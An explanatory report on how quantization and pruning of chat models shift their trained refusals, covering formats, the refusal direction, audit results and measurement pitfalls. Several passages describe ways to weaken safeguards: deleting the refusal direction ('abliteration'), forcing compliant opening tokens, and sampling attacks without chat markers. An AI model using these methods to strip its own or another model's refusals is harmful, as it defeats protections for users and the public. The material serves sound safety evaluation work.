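# How quantization and pruning affect safety tuning in compressed language models

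## How language models are compressed and how refusal is trained and measured

A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical weights that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers usually release the weights as 16-bit numbers. Model compression makes a smaller copy, either by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, or by pruning, which deletes some weights. People run such copies on phones and laptops, which often lack the memory for the 16-bit model. Most chat models also go through safety tuning, a stage of training that teaches them to decline harmful requests. Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the model developers evaluate is usually not the copy people run, and that audits of such copies have produced conflicting results even on whether they refuse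 more or less often. In this report, the *original* is the 16-bit model, and a *build* is a compressed copy made with one tool in one format.

The main reason to compress a model is to save memory. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so 3 billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each and about 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits each. A smaller model also tends to generate text faster, because the processor has to read the weights again for every new token, and on consumer hardware the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports this from profiling a 7-billion-weight model on a gaming graphics card.

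### Rounding weights to a few levels

A 4-bit code can take 16 values, so a quantizer (the program that makes the build) has to map every weight to one of 16 levels. If a small group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45, 16 evenly spaced levels divide that range of 0.75 into 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.12 falls between the levels 0.10 and 0.15, so the quantizer rounds it to 0.10, the nearer level, with an error of −0.02. No weight in this group can be off by more than half a step, or 0.025.

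The file does not contain the number 0.10. It contains the code 8 for this weight and two numbers that the whole group shares, the step *s* (usually known as the scale) and the lowest value *m*. To use the weight, the program computes

*ŵ* = *s* × *q* + *m* = 0.05 × 8 − 0.30 = 0.10,

where *q* is the code. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, the step in the same group shrinks to about 0.003, and the largest possible error is 17 times smaller. As a rule of thumb, according to Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, each extra bit cuts the variance of the error by a factor of about four.

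One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight in the example were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.10. Quantizers therefore divide each weight matrix into small groups and give each group its own scale, which takes extra memory. In the default 4-bit format of mlx-lm, a tool for running models on Apple computers, 64 weights share a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset. These add half a bit per weight, for a total of 4.50 bits. Kaya gives 5.00 bits for groups of 32 and 8.50 for the 8-bit format. In the default 4-bit format, the rounding error of a typical weight matrix is about 9% of the matrix's magnitude.

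Most builds for personal computers quantize only the weights. According to Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, the program turns the quantized weights back into ordinary numbers when it needs them for a computation. Some schemes for larger machines also round the activations, the numbers each layer computes from the prompt, usually to 8 bits.

### How the common formats differ

Round-to-nearest, the procedure used in the worked example, needs only the weights. GPTQ and AWQ also need *calibration text*, a sample that the quantizer runs through the model to find which weights most affect its output.

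GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is designed to preserve a layer's output. It looks for quantized weights *Ŵ* that make ‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖² small, where *W* is the layer's original weight matrix and *X* is the inputs that reach the layer from the calibration text. It rounds the matrix column by column, and after each column it adjusts the unrounded weights to offset the error in the output. A weight can therefore end up on a level other than the one nearest its original value.

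AWQ reduces rounding error in the weights that multiply the largest inputs. In the experiment that motivated it, Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older open model, to 3 bits, and its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts reference text. At a value of 10, the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were picking among ten equally likely ones.) They then kept 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits, a channel being the set of weights that multiply one input. Perplexity fell to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit numbers in one matrix is awkward for hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the weights in the important channels by a factor greater than one before rounding and divides the matching inputs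 by the same factor. This scaling leaves the product unchanged and shrinks the rounding error in those channels roughly in proportion to the factor.

NF4, introduced in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), places its 16 levels at quantiles of a normal distribution, close together near zero and further apart towards the ends. This spacing suits trained weights, which cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve. The quantizer divides each block of 64 weights by the largest absolute value in the block and stores the nearest level for each weight. It needs no calibration text.

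GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, and it covers a whole family of quantization types. Q8_0 stores 8-bit codes in blocks of 32 weights with one scale per block. Q4_K_M mostly stores 4-bit codes, in super-blocks of 256 weights that split into blocks of 32 with scales of their own, a layout that *Llamas on the Web* (2026) describes. Q2_K uses 2-bit codes, which allow only four levels, in blocks of 16. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool gives these figures for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta:

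| Format | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 (original) | 16.00 | 14.96 | 29 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 | 51 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 | 72 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 | 80 |

The names of llama.cpp's quantization formats understate how many bits each weight takes. According to a comment in the source file *k quants*, the 2-bit blocks take about 2.6 bits per weight with their scales, and the default recipe raises the file's average further by keeping some matrices at higher precision. The average also varies with the model. Kurt lists Q4_K_M at roughly 4.5 bits, while Kaya's Q4_K_M builds of smaller models came to 5.00. Whoever makes the build can supply calibration text in the form of an importance matrix. The llama.cpp documentation highly recommends this, but it is optional, so two files with the same label can contain different weights.

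All of these methods work on a finished model, so they are called post-training quantization. They take little computation. Frantar and colleagues quantized models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on one graphics processor. In quantization-aware training, developers instead simulate the rounding while they train or fine-tune the model, so that the weights adapt to it. This takes far more computation. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by itself, which makes it harder to tell whether quantization caused a change in behaviour. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) excludes quantization-aware training for that reason.

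### Pruning and calibration text

Pruning sets individual weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network, such as entire layers. *Sparsity* is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero. Magnitude pruning zeroes the weights closest to zero. Wanda, a popular alternative, also accounts for the size of each weight's inputs on calibration text. Scattered zeros save no memory unless the file format skips them, because a stored zero takes up as much space as any other number.

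The calibration text can be short. Kaya calibrated the AWQ and GPTQ versions in that study on 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens. The text's content may matter more than its length, since a weight that matters mainly for refusals could look dispensable if the sample contains no harmful requests. To account for this, Chhabra and Khalili ran Wanda on two kinds of text, one made of general instructions with no safety-related prompts and the other of harmful requests and a chat model's refusals.

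### Safety tuning

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text but gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually add this tendency in two stages. In supervised training, they show the model example conversations, including harmful requests followed by refusals, and adjust the weights to make the example replies more probable. In preference training, they take two replies to the same request, one of which people or another model have marked as better, and make that reply more probable relative to the other. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, do this directly from the pairs. Others first train a reward model to predict the preferences, then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The training data normally also includes harmless requests with helpful replies, since otherwise the model could learn to refuse everything.

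Much of what this training changes is in the first few tokens of a reply. A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so a reply that opens with an apology and "I can't" will very likely continue as a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure, here is" will most likely give the user what they asked for. Kaya measured this effect by writing the first tokens of a compliant reply into the model's turn and letting the model continue. On 562 harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model from Alibaba, produced harmful content in 1.6% of replies with no forced tokens, 10.9% with two and 18.0% with eight. The figures for Meta's original Llama-3.2-3B were 6.4%, 29.0% and 30.6%, so two tokens accounted for nearly all of the increase. Compression slightly perturbs every stage of this computation. If this changes one early token, the rest of the reply may follow it, toward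 refusal or compliance.

### The refusal direction

While a model processes a prompt, it holds a list of a few thousand numbers for each token at each layer. One can treat such a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these activations on harmful and on harmless requests and took the difference of the averages:

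*r* = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

This vector *r* is the *refusal direction*. Each combination of layer and token position yields a candidate. Researchers test on new prompts whether deleting a candidate stops the model from refusing harmful requests and whether adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, then keep the candidate that works best. Chhabra and Khalili, who used the same method, computed the averages from 128 requests of each kind and chose among the candidates using 32 of each.

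Deleting a direction means removing the part of each activation that points along it. If *r̂* is the direction *r* scaled to length one, the activation *x* becomes *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*, and everything at right angles to *r̂* is unchanged. The product *r̂* · *x*, called the projection, is how far along the direction an activation lies, and researchers can compare it between an original model and a compressed build. Arditi and colleagues found that chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply with them after the deletion, and that adding *r* made models refuse harmless instructions. Applying the same deletion permanently to the weights produces what hobbyists call an "abliterated" model.

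*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals and found that the directions differ. Those for refusals on safety grounds are closer to one another than to those for refusals because the model lacks some ability. Steering models along these directions, however, produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) reviews studies that separate a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. These studies report that a model can still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. A compressed model may therefore keep its refusal direction and still behave differently from the original, so its behaviour has to be measured separately.

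### Rates, net shift and churn

The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The *attack success rate* is the share that it fulfils, whether the request is stated plainly or disguised by a jailbreak, for example as part of a story. The two rates do not always add up to 100%, because some replies are incoherent or stop before providing anything that was requested.

Both rates depend on the test set-up as much as on the model. Chhabra and Khalili attacked the uncompressed Llama-2-7B-Chat by manipulating how it samples tokens. The attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests with the usual markers around the user's turn and on 27% without them. Comparing a compressed model with its original is therefore informative only if both are tested with the same prompts, markers and sampling.

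*Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests. Measuring it requires a separate set of harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal rate on harmful ones. XSTest, a common choice, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. Kaya's three original models fully or partly refused between 17% and 26% of these prompts.

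To compare a build with its original, researchers give both the same prompts and look at the pairs of labels. Here R stands for a refusal and C for compliance with a harmful request:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | C | 80% |
| Build | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | C | R | C | 80% |

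The original refused prompt 8 and complied with prompt 9, and the build does the reverse. Both refuse 80% of the prompts, so the *net shift* is zero, but two of the ten labels changed, so the *churn* is 20%. If prompt 9 had kept its label, the refusal rate would have dropped to 70%, a net shift of −10 percentage points, and the churn would have been 10%. In general, if *b* prompts out of *n* go from refusal to compliance and *c* go the other way, the net shift in the refusal rate is (*c* − *b*)/*n* and the churn is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. The net shift in the attack success rate has the opposite sign. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for such pairs, uses only the prompts that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as *b* and *c*.

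Real builds show the same pattern as the ten prompts. With eight forced tokens, the 8-bit builds of Kaya's three models changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. Labels also change without compression. When Kaya sampled tokens at random from the same two original models, two runs with identical weights produced different labels on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A list of prompts on which a build now complies therefore proves little without a count of the changes in the other direction.

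### Labelling the replies

All of these numbers require deciding whether each reply is a refusal. The easiest method is to search the reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry". Chhabra and Khalili, like many before them, count an attack as successful if no such phrase occurs. A keyword search does not detect whether a reply contains anything harmful. It counts a reply that apologizes and then complies as a refusal, and it counts gibberish from a model badly damaged by compression as a successful attack. It also fails when the experimenter has already written the opening of the reply, where the phrases would appear.

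A *judge model* is a second language model that reads the request and the reply and assigns the label. It can handle varied wording and thousands of replies, but it can err consistently in one direction. After a forced start, Kaya's judge labeled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labeling. Much of the gap came from replies cut off at the 128-token limit, because the judge tended to count only harmful content already present, while the human annotator also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. If a judge makes the same errors on the original and the build, some of them cancel in the net shift, but not if one of the two writes longer preambles or breaks off more often.

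Researchers check the other methods against human labels. The main weakness of human labels is their cost, which keeps samples small and annotators few. Kaya, the only annotator in the forced-start comparison, labelled 800 of its 3,372 replies, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed.

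## How ordinary quantization changes refusal rates

This section covers ordinary quantized builds, which most people make or download only to fit a model in memory. It excludes models that an attacker has prepared so that quantizing them brings out harmful behaviour. Audits of ordinary builds reach conflicting conclusions. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that quantization consistently makes models less safe. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that it usually makes no difference to safety.

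Prasad and Pal compared the 16-bit originals of nine chat models from six families with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions. They generated about 322,000 replies across 161 combinations of model, version and temperature, using six temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its tokens). Six judge models labelled the replies.

In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion weights on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions. They used the two formats that come with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models: NF4, which uses 4 bits, and LLM.int8(), which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits but keeps the most extreme activations at 16. The models always generated the most probable next token, up to a limit of 64 tokens.

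Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four rounding methods on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The figures below are from the paper's first version (February 2025). The prompts came from XSafety, an existing set of unsafe questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how likely a model would be to decline each English question. The researchers dropped every question that averaged below 50%, then removed poor ones by hand, leaving a new set of 1,067 questions called OpenSafetyMini. Google's Gemma-2-27B judged the replies and agreed with human raters on 92% of them.

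### Eight bits

Quantizing to 8 bits barely changes refusal rates on average. Across the eight small models Abbas and colleagues tested, the originals refused 58.0% of harmful prompts and the 8-bit versions refused 59.4%. Seven of the models showed no significant change, and the refusal rate of the eighth, Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B, rose by 10.2 percentage points. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* reports similar results for a larger model, Gemma-7B. The original gave safe replies to 92.9% of harmful English prompts, compared with 93.1% under LLM.int8() and 92.4% under FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the original's score, 1.5 points.

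The one failure in the same table is Gemma-7B quantized with SmoothQuant, a method that shifts part of the activations' range into the weights and then, in its usual form, rounds both to 8 bits. Of the model's replies, 99.8% were invalid and counted as neither safe nor unsafe. A keyword search for refusals would probably have shown an almost total loss of refusal.

Individual refusal labels can also change while the overall rate stays nearly the same. Under LLM.int8(), a prompt's label can depend on which other prompts are processed in the same batch. Abbas and colleagues generated replies to the 520 AdvBench prompts twice in batches of eight, once in the original order and once shuffled. For the 16-bit SmolLM2-1.7B, 92% of the replies were identical in the two orders, and one refusal label changed. For the 8-bit build, only 4% were identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and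 20 in the other. For Gemma-3-1B, 50 labels changed in the 8-bit build and 7 in the original. Quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate by a similar amount in both orders (9.2 points in one, 10.0 in the other).

This dependence on batching seems to come from rounding the activations. Changing a batch's shape alters the activations very slightly, even at 16 bits. If a value lies close to the boundary between two 8-bit levels, that tiny difference can push it across and grow to a whole step. Abbas and colleagues checked this on 500 multiple-choice questions. When they kept the activations at 16 bits, rearranging the batches changed at most 0.6% of answers, the same as for the original models. When they instead switched off the special treatment of extreme activations, the dependence remained in five of six models. NF4, which rounds only the weights, was barely affected, with at most 0.4%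 of answers changing. Comparing single replies from an LLM.int8() build with those of its original therefore requires keeping the batches the same, or some of the changes will come from the batching.

### Four bits

In seven of Prasad and Pal's nine models, the 4-bit build had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear damage was mainly in SmolLM3-3B, a small Hugging Face model that was already the weakest of the nine. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

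Abbas and colleagues found more damage in even smaller models. The table shows the percentage-point change from each original model to its NF4 build. A dagger marks changes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | Harmful prompts whose label changed | Refusal of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −4.0† | 4.4% | not significant |
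| SmolLM2-360M | −9.8† | 11.0% | −7.2† |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +1.0 | 5.2% | +22.4† |
| Gemma-3-1B | −6.2† | 17.7% | not significant |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | +1.2 | 2.7% | not significant |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.4 | 0.8% | +5.2† |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.8 | 0.8% | −15.2† |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −18.5† | 28.1% | not significant |

Refusal fell significantly in four models and did not rise significantly in any. The second and third columns together show how many prompts moved each way. SmolLM2-1.7B stopped refusing about 121 of the 520 prompts and started refusing about 25 others. Gemma-3-1B stopped refusing about 62 and started refusing about 30, so roughly a third of its changed labels were changes to refusal. The direction can also depend on the format, since the 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B refused more often than the original.

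The last column covers the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. Average over-refusal across all eight models barely changed, from 18.6% for the originals to 19.1% at 4 bits, because large increases in some models offset large decreases in others. Qwen2.5-0.5B showed no sign of damage on harmful prompts, but it refused 22.4 percentage points more of the safe ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B arguably improved, because it still refused almost every harmful prompt and refused far fewer safe ones.

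### How detectors distort the change

Abbas and colleagues also examined how much of the measured drop in refusal was real. They tested a common kind of detector, which searches for 30 refusal phrases in the first 200 characters of a reply. It found only a third of the refusals in a sample of 90 human-labeled replies that deliberately over-represented two known failures. One model family wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe that the phrase list did not contain, and some refusals followed a long preamble and began after the 200th character. A corrected detector, which normalizes the apostrophes and searches the whole reply, found 80% of the refusals.

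A detector that makes the same errors on the original and the build can shrink a real change but cannot create one. Let *π* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of refusals that the detector recognizes, and *c* the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. The measured rate is then

*m* = *sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*).

With subscript 0 for the original and 1 for the build, the measured change is

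*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*s*₀ + *c*₀ − 1)(*π*₁ − *π*₀) + (*s*₁ − *s*₀)*π*₁ − (*c*₁ − *c*₀)(1 − *π*₁).

The first product is the true change, scaled down by the detector's general inaccuracy. The other two terms are zero unless the detector's accuracy differs between the original and the quantized build. Suppose both models refuse 60% of prompts, but quantization changes the wording of some refusals, so the detector recognizes 80% of them in the original and 75% in the build. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other replies as refusals in both models, the measured refusal rate drops from 52% to 49%, although the true rate is unchanged.

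To estimate the true rates, Abbas and colleagues sorted all AdvBench replies into four groups by whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether a safety classifier found harm. They then used the human labels to estimate the share of real refusals in each group. The corrected detector had measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, averaged over the eight models. The estimate based on human labels was 3.6 points, and the other 1.1 points were detector error. Replies that provided something harmful rose by 2.6 points, from 28.0% to 30.6%, and replies that neither refused nor did harm accounted for the remaining 1.0 point or so of the estimated drop.

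This estimate is less certain than its narrow interval (1.7 to 3.5 points for the rise in harmful replies) suggests. It assumes that within each group the share of harmful replies is the same for originals and builds. If the share were 2.6 points lower in the 4-bit builds, the rise would vanish, and the 51 relevant labelled replies are far too few to show whether it is. The two annotators also often disagreed about what a refusal was, with a Cohen's κ of only 0.425 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The direction of the effect is more certain, because WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-weight classifier, recorded a 4.2-point drop in refusal and matched the corrected detector on the direction of change in all eight models.

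### Rounding methods at four and two bits

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantization methods on the same models. AWQ and QUIK round each weight separately, though QUIK leaves the most sensitive parts of each matrix unrounded. AQLM and QuIP# use *vector quantization*, which encodes a small group of weights together. At 2 bits per weight, a group of eight weights has 16 bits, enough to pick one of 65,536 patterns. Rounding each weight to one of four levels gives the same number of combinations, but they lie on a regular grid, while a vector quantizer can place its patterns where groups of weights actually occur. AQLM builds each pattern by adding entries from several learned tables. QuIP# first mixes the weights with a Hadamard transform, which spreads unusually large values over many positions so that no single weight widens the range the quantizer has to cover.

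These are the percentages of safe replies on OpenSafetyMini, as judged by Gemma-2-27B:

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. It left Llama's score unchanged but lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points, while AWQ lowered Mistral's by only 1.7. With 1,067 questions, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so the largest gaps are too big to come from chance in the choice of questions. They could still be specific to these builds, because each cell of the table comes from a single build. The results are evidence against any general ranking of 4-bit methods by safety. They also limit what Prasad and Pal's study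 of nine models can show about bit width. It used GPTQ for every 8-bit build and AWQ for every 4-bit build, so a difference between the two could come from the method rather than the bit width.

The 2-bit AQLM build of Llama was about as safe as the 4-bit AWQ build and safer than the 4-bit QuIP# build. On Mistral, 2-bit AQLM was slightly safer than 4-bit QUIK. Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization is the safest choice at 2 bits, but both methods they tested at that width were vector methods, so they have no comparison with ordinary rounding. They also tested only post-training methods, describing quantization-aware training as computationally infeasible for large models.

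Five linguists rated four of the Llama models by hand, labeling unsafe replies separately from errors, meaning gibberish or repeated text. For the original, 7.4% of replies were unsafe and 0.7% were errors. For 2-bit QuIP#, these figures rose to 13.5% and 6.3%. Safe replies fell by 11.8 points, and nearly half of that drop came from the increase in errors. Based on the judge model's labels, the drop was 8.8 points. The raters found the 4-bit QUIK build nearly indistinguishable from the original, with 7.8% unsafe replies. By comparison, an abliterated Llama, whose refusal direction had been deliberately removed, gave unsafe replies to 37.0% of the questions.

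Kharinaev and colleagues also ran SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The abliterated Llama scored 73.9%, the same as the original, so the test evidently does not measure how readily a model refuses. Quantizing Llama to 2 bits with AQLM lowered its SafetyBench score by 14.1 points but its share of safe replies by only 4.0 points.

Other studies also found more problems below 4 bits. Kaya reports that Park and colleagues (2026) started the model's replies with compliant text in GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Kaya also reports that *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found no Q4_K_M build whose refusal rate changed by more than 3 percentage points, while the rates of AWQ, GPTQ and 2- to 3-bit GGUF builds changed by up to 57.

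### Model size and weak safety tuning

A common explanation for such differences is that small models have less redundancy, so the same rounding error does more damage. In *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks for quantized models, quantization raised the attack success rate of a 7-billion-weight model by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 points on a second set of prompts, while the rate for a 13-billion-weight model fell slightly on both. This is weak evidence that size matters, because the paper compares only one model of each size and the two could differ in other ways that affect refusal. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) warn that small quantized models on phones may answer harmful questions without any jailbreak. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of an NF4 build doing so where the original had refused, but ordinary churn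 would also produce a single changed reply.

Among the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, size explains very little of the change in refusals. The largest, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost the most refusals. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is nearly as large, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B hardly changed.

The strength of the original model's safety tuning may matter more. A model that refuses by a wide margin can tolerate more rounding error before its choice of opening words changes than one that only just refuses. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the harmful prompts at 16 bits and lost less than a percentage point at 4 bits. SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety of Prasad and Pal's nine models before compression, was the one that clearly deteriorated. The comparison between Llama and Mistral fits this explanation only partly. Kharinaev and colleagues chose Mistral-7B as their model without safety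 alignment, and it lost more than Llama with both methods at 2 bits, but Llama lost more at 4 bits with AWQ and with QuIP#. Gemma-3-1B also fits poorly, because it refused 90.8% of the harmful prompts at 16 bits and still lost 6.2 points.

Prasad and Pal found the clearest damage in SmolLM3-3B, and in tests by Abbas and colleagues, SmolLM2-1.7B and SmolLM2-360M lost the most refusals. All three models belong to Hugging Face's SmolLM series, so one developer's training recipe may explain much of the pattern that weakly tuned small models are damaged most.

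### Sampling temperature

A model gives each possible next token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and at temperature *T* the token's probability is proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). Suppose a refusing first token scores 2 points higher than a compliant one, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model then starts with the compliant token about 12% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 2% of the time at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0, which many safety tests use, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so it always refuses.

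Sampling can make a model unpredictable without changing its average much. If a model complies with a request 12% of the time, its attack success rate for that request is 12%, but two independent replies have a 21% chance of disagreeing, and ten replies have a 72% chance of including at least one disagreement. Prasad and Pal measured this instability with a rate they call DFR. For vulnerable models it reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. They regard sampling as a larger risk than quantization and recommend reporting how stable the replies are over several samples, as well as the average. As the example shows, instability figures can depend heavily on the number of replies sampled per prompt, which makes them hard to compare between studies.

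*The Instability of Safety* (2025) also found more instability at higher temperatures, with the share of flipped decisions for Llama-3.1-8B rising from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at 1.0. The evidence on whether higher temperatures make models more harmful on average is mixed. Across that study's four models, compliance with harmful requests was lowest at 1.0, possibly because the replies became less coherent and so less useful to someone seeking harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always made Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no discernible effect on Mistral-based ones.

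The damage that quantization and high-temperature sampling do to refusals mostly overlaps. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 10% at temperature 0, and that quantization alone raises it to 15% and sampling alone to 18%. If the effects simply added up, the two together would raise it to 23%. A higher rate would mean that they amplify each other, and a lower one that they overlap. Prasad and Pal's index of this interaction, which is negative when the combined damage is smaller than the sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. A likely reason for the overlap is that both act on the same borderline requests. If rounding already makes the model comply with a request, sampling cannot add a second failure, and may sometimes restore the refusal. This finding comes from one study, which used one rounding method at each bit width.

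### Where the audits agree

The next table shows the results as percentage-point changes from the original model. The studies used different prompts and measured different things (refusals, safe replies or successful attacks), so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Study | Model | Measure | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | eight models under 2 billion weights, average | refusals | +1.4 | −4.7 | – |
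| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | successful attacks | – | +17.5 | – |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral-7B | safe replies | – | −8.4 to −1.7 | −14.7 to −6.9 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | safe replies | – | −8.6 to +0.2 | −8.8 to −4.0 |
| *Preserving Fairness and Safety* | Gemma-7B, without SmoothQuant | safe replies | −0.5 to +0.2 | – | – |

The best-supported pattern is that 8-bit builds are mostly harmless. It holds across different formats and model sizes, and Prasad and Pal judge 8-bit builds reasonable for well-aligned models. The exceptions are one format that broke a model outright and one small model that refused more. The evidence that 2- to 3-bit builds are riskier comes from fewer models, and AQLM's results suggest that the risk depends on how the quantizer uses those bits. The method rankings at 4 bits come only from Kharinaev and colleagues, and the large swings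 in over-refusal come only from Abbas and colleagues.

The two headline conclusions at the start of this section conflict less than they seem to. *Preserving Fairness and Safety* tested Korean and Arabic as well as English and found the decline especially pronounced outside English. The changes in English were small. Gemma-7B's rate of safe replies was 0.7 points higher under AWQ and 0.5 points higher under GPTQ than at 16 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 2.6 points lower under AWQ, but invalid replies accounted for nearly half of that drop, and the original model's score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Similarly, "usually neutral" can be true of nine models even if the attack success rate doubles for one of them. Kharinaev and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which models resisted complex jailbreaks better after quantization than before.

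At 4 bits, neither bit width nor model size predicts how a particular build will behave. The rounding method matters, and the calibration text may too. *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* varies the calibration text in its tests. Separating these effects from random error requires many quantized builds of one model, plus unquantized copies whose weights have been perturbed by the same amount. Kaya's experiment uses this design.

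## Why 4-bit versions of the same model behave differently

Two 4-bit builds of the same model can refuse at different rates, and there are two broad explanations. The first is that the direction of the change depends on the model. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so almost any disturbance of the weights might make one model more compliant and another less. Audits would then disagree because they tested different models. The second is that the change depends on the exact pattern of the rounding error, which differs between formats and tools even at the same bit width. Kaya tried to separate these explanations by changing the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in patterns that no quantizer would produce, and checking whether refusal changed in the same way. *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (2024) had already compared quantization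 with artificial disturbances for general performance. Kaya reports that quantization and the artificial disturbances had similar effects in some model families and different effects in others.

Kaya tested three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds use mlx-lm's default 4-bit format, which rounds each weight to the nearest level. In the main tests, the models generated at most 128 tokens with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

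### The 8-bit comparison

Kaya first measured how much the judge model's labels change under 8-bit quantization, which should not matter because an 8-bit build predicts text almost exactly as well as its original. Running each original model twice gave identical text for all 100 prompts tested, both for Qwen2.5-3B and for Llama-3.2-3B. But only 8% of Qwen2.5-3B's 8-bit replies, 35% of Llama-3.2-3B's and 7% of Qwen3-4B's matched the original's token for token. The label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, though the overall rate of harmful replies barely changed. Kaya attributes the changed labels to replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing, where one different early token can decide the outcome.

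Labels seem to change less often when the output is short. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested two models that output decisions instead of long replies. Their 8-bit llama.cpp builds changed only about 1% of decisions, and restarting llama.cpp with the same weights changed none. With vLLM, another program for running models, a restart alone changed up to 22 decisions, about as many as 8-bit quantization did in llama.cpp. A comparison of builds therefore also needs to measure how much the software's output varies between restarts.

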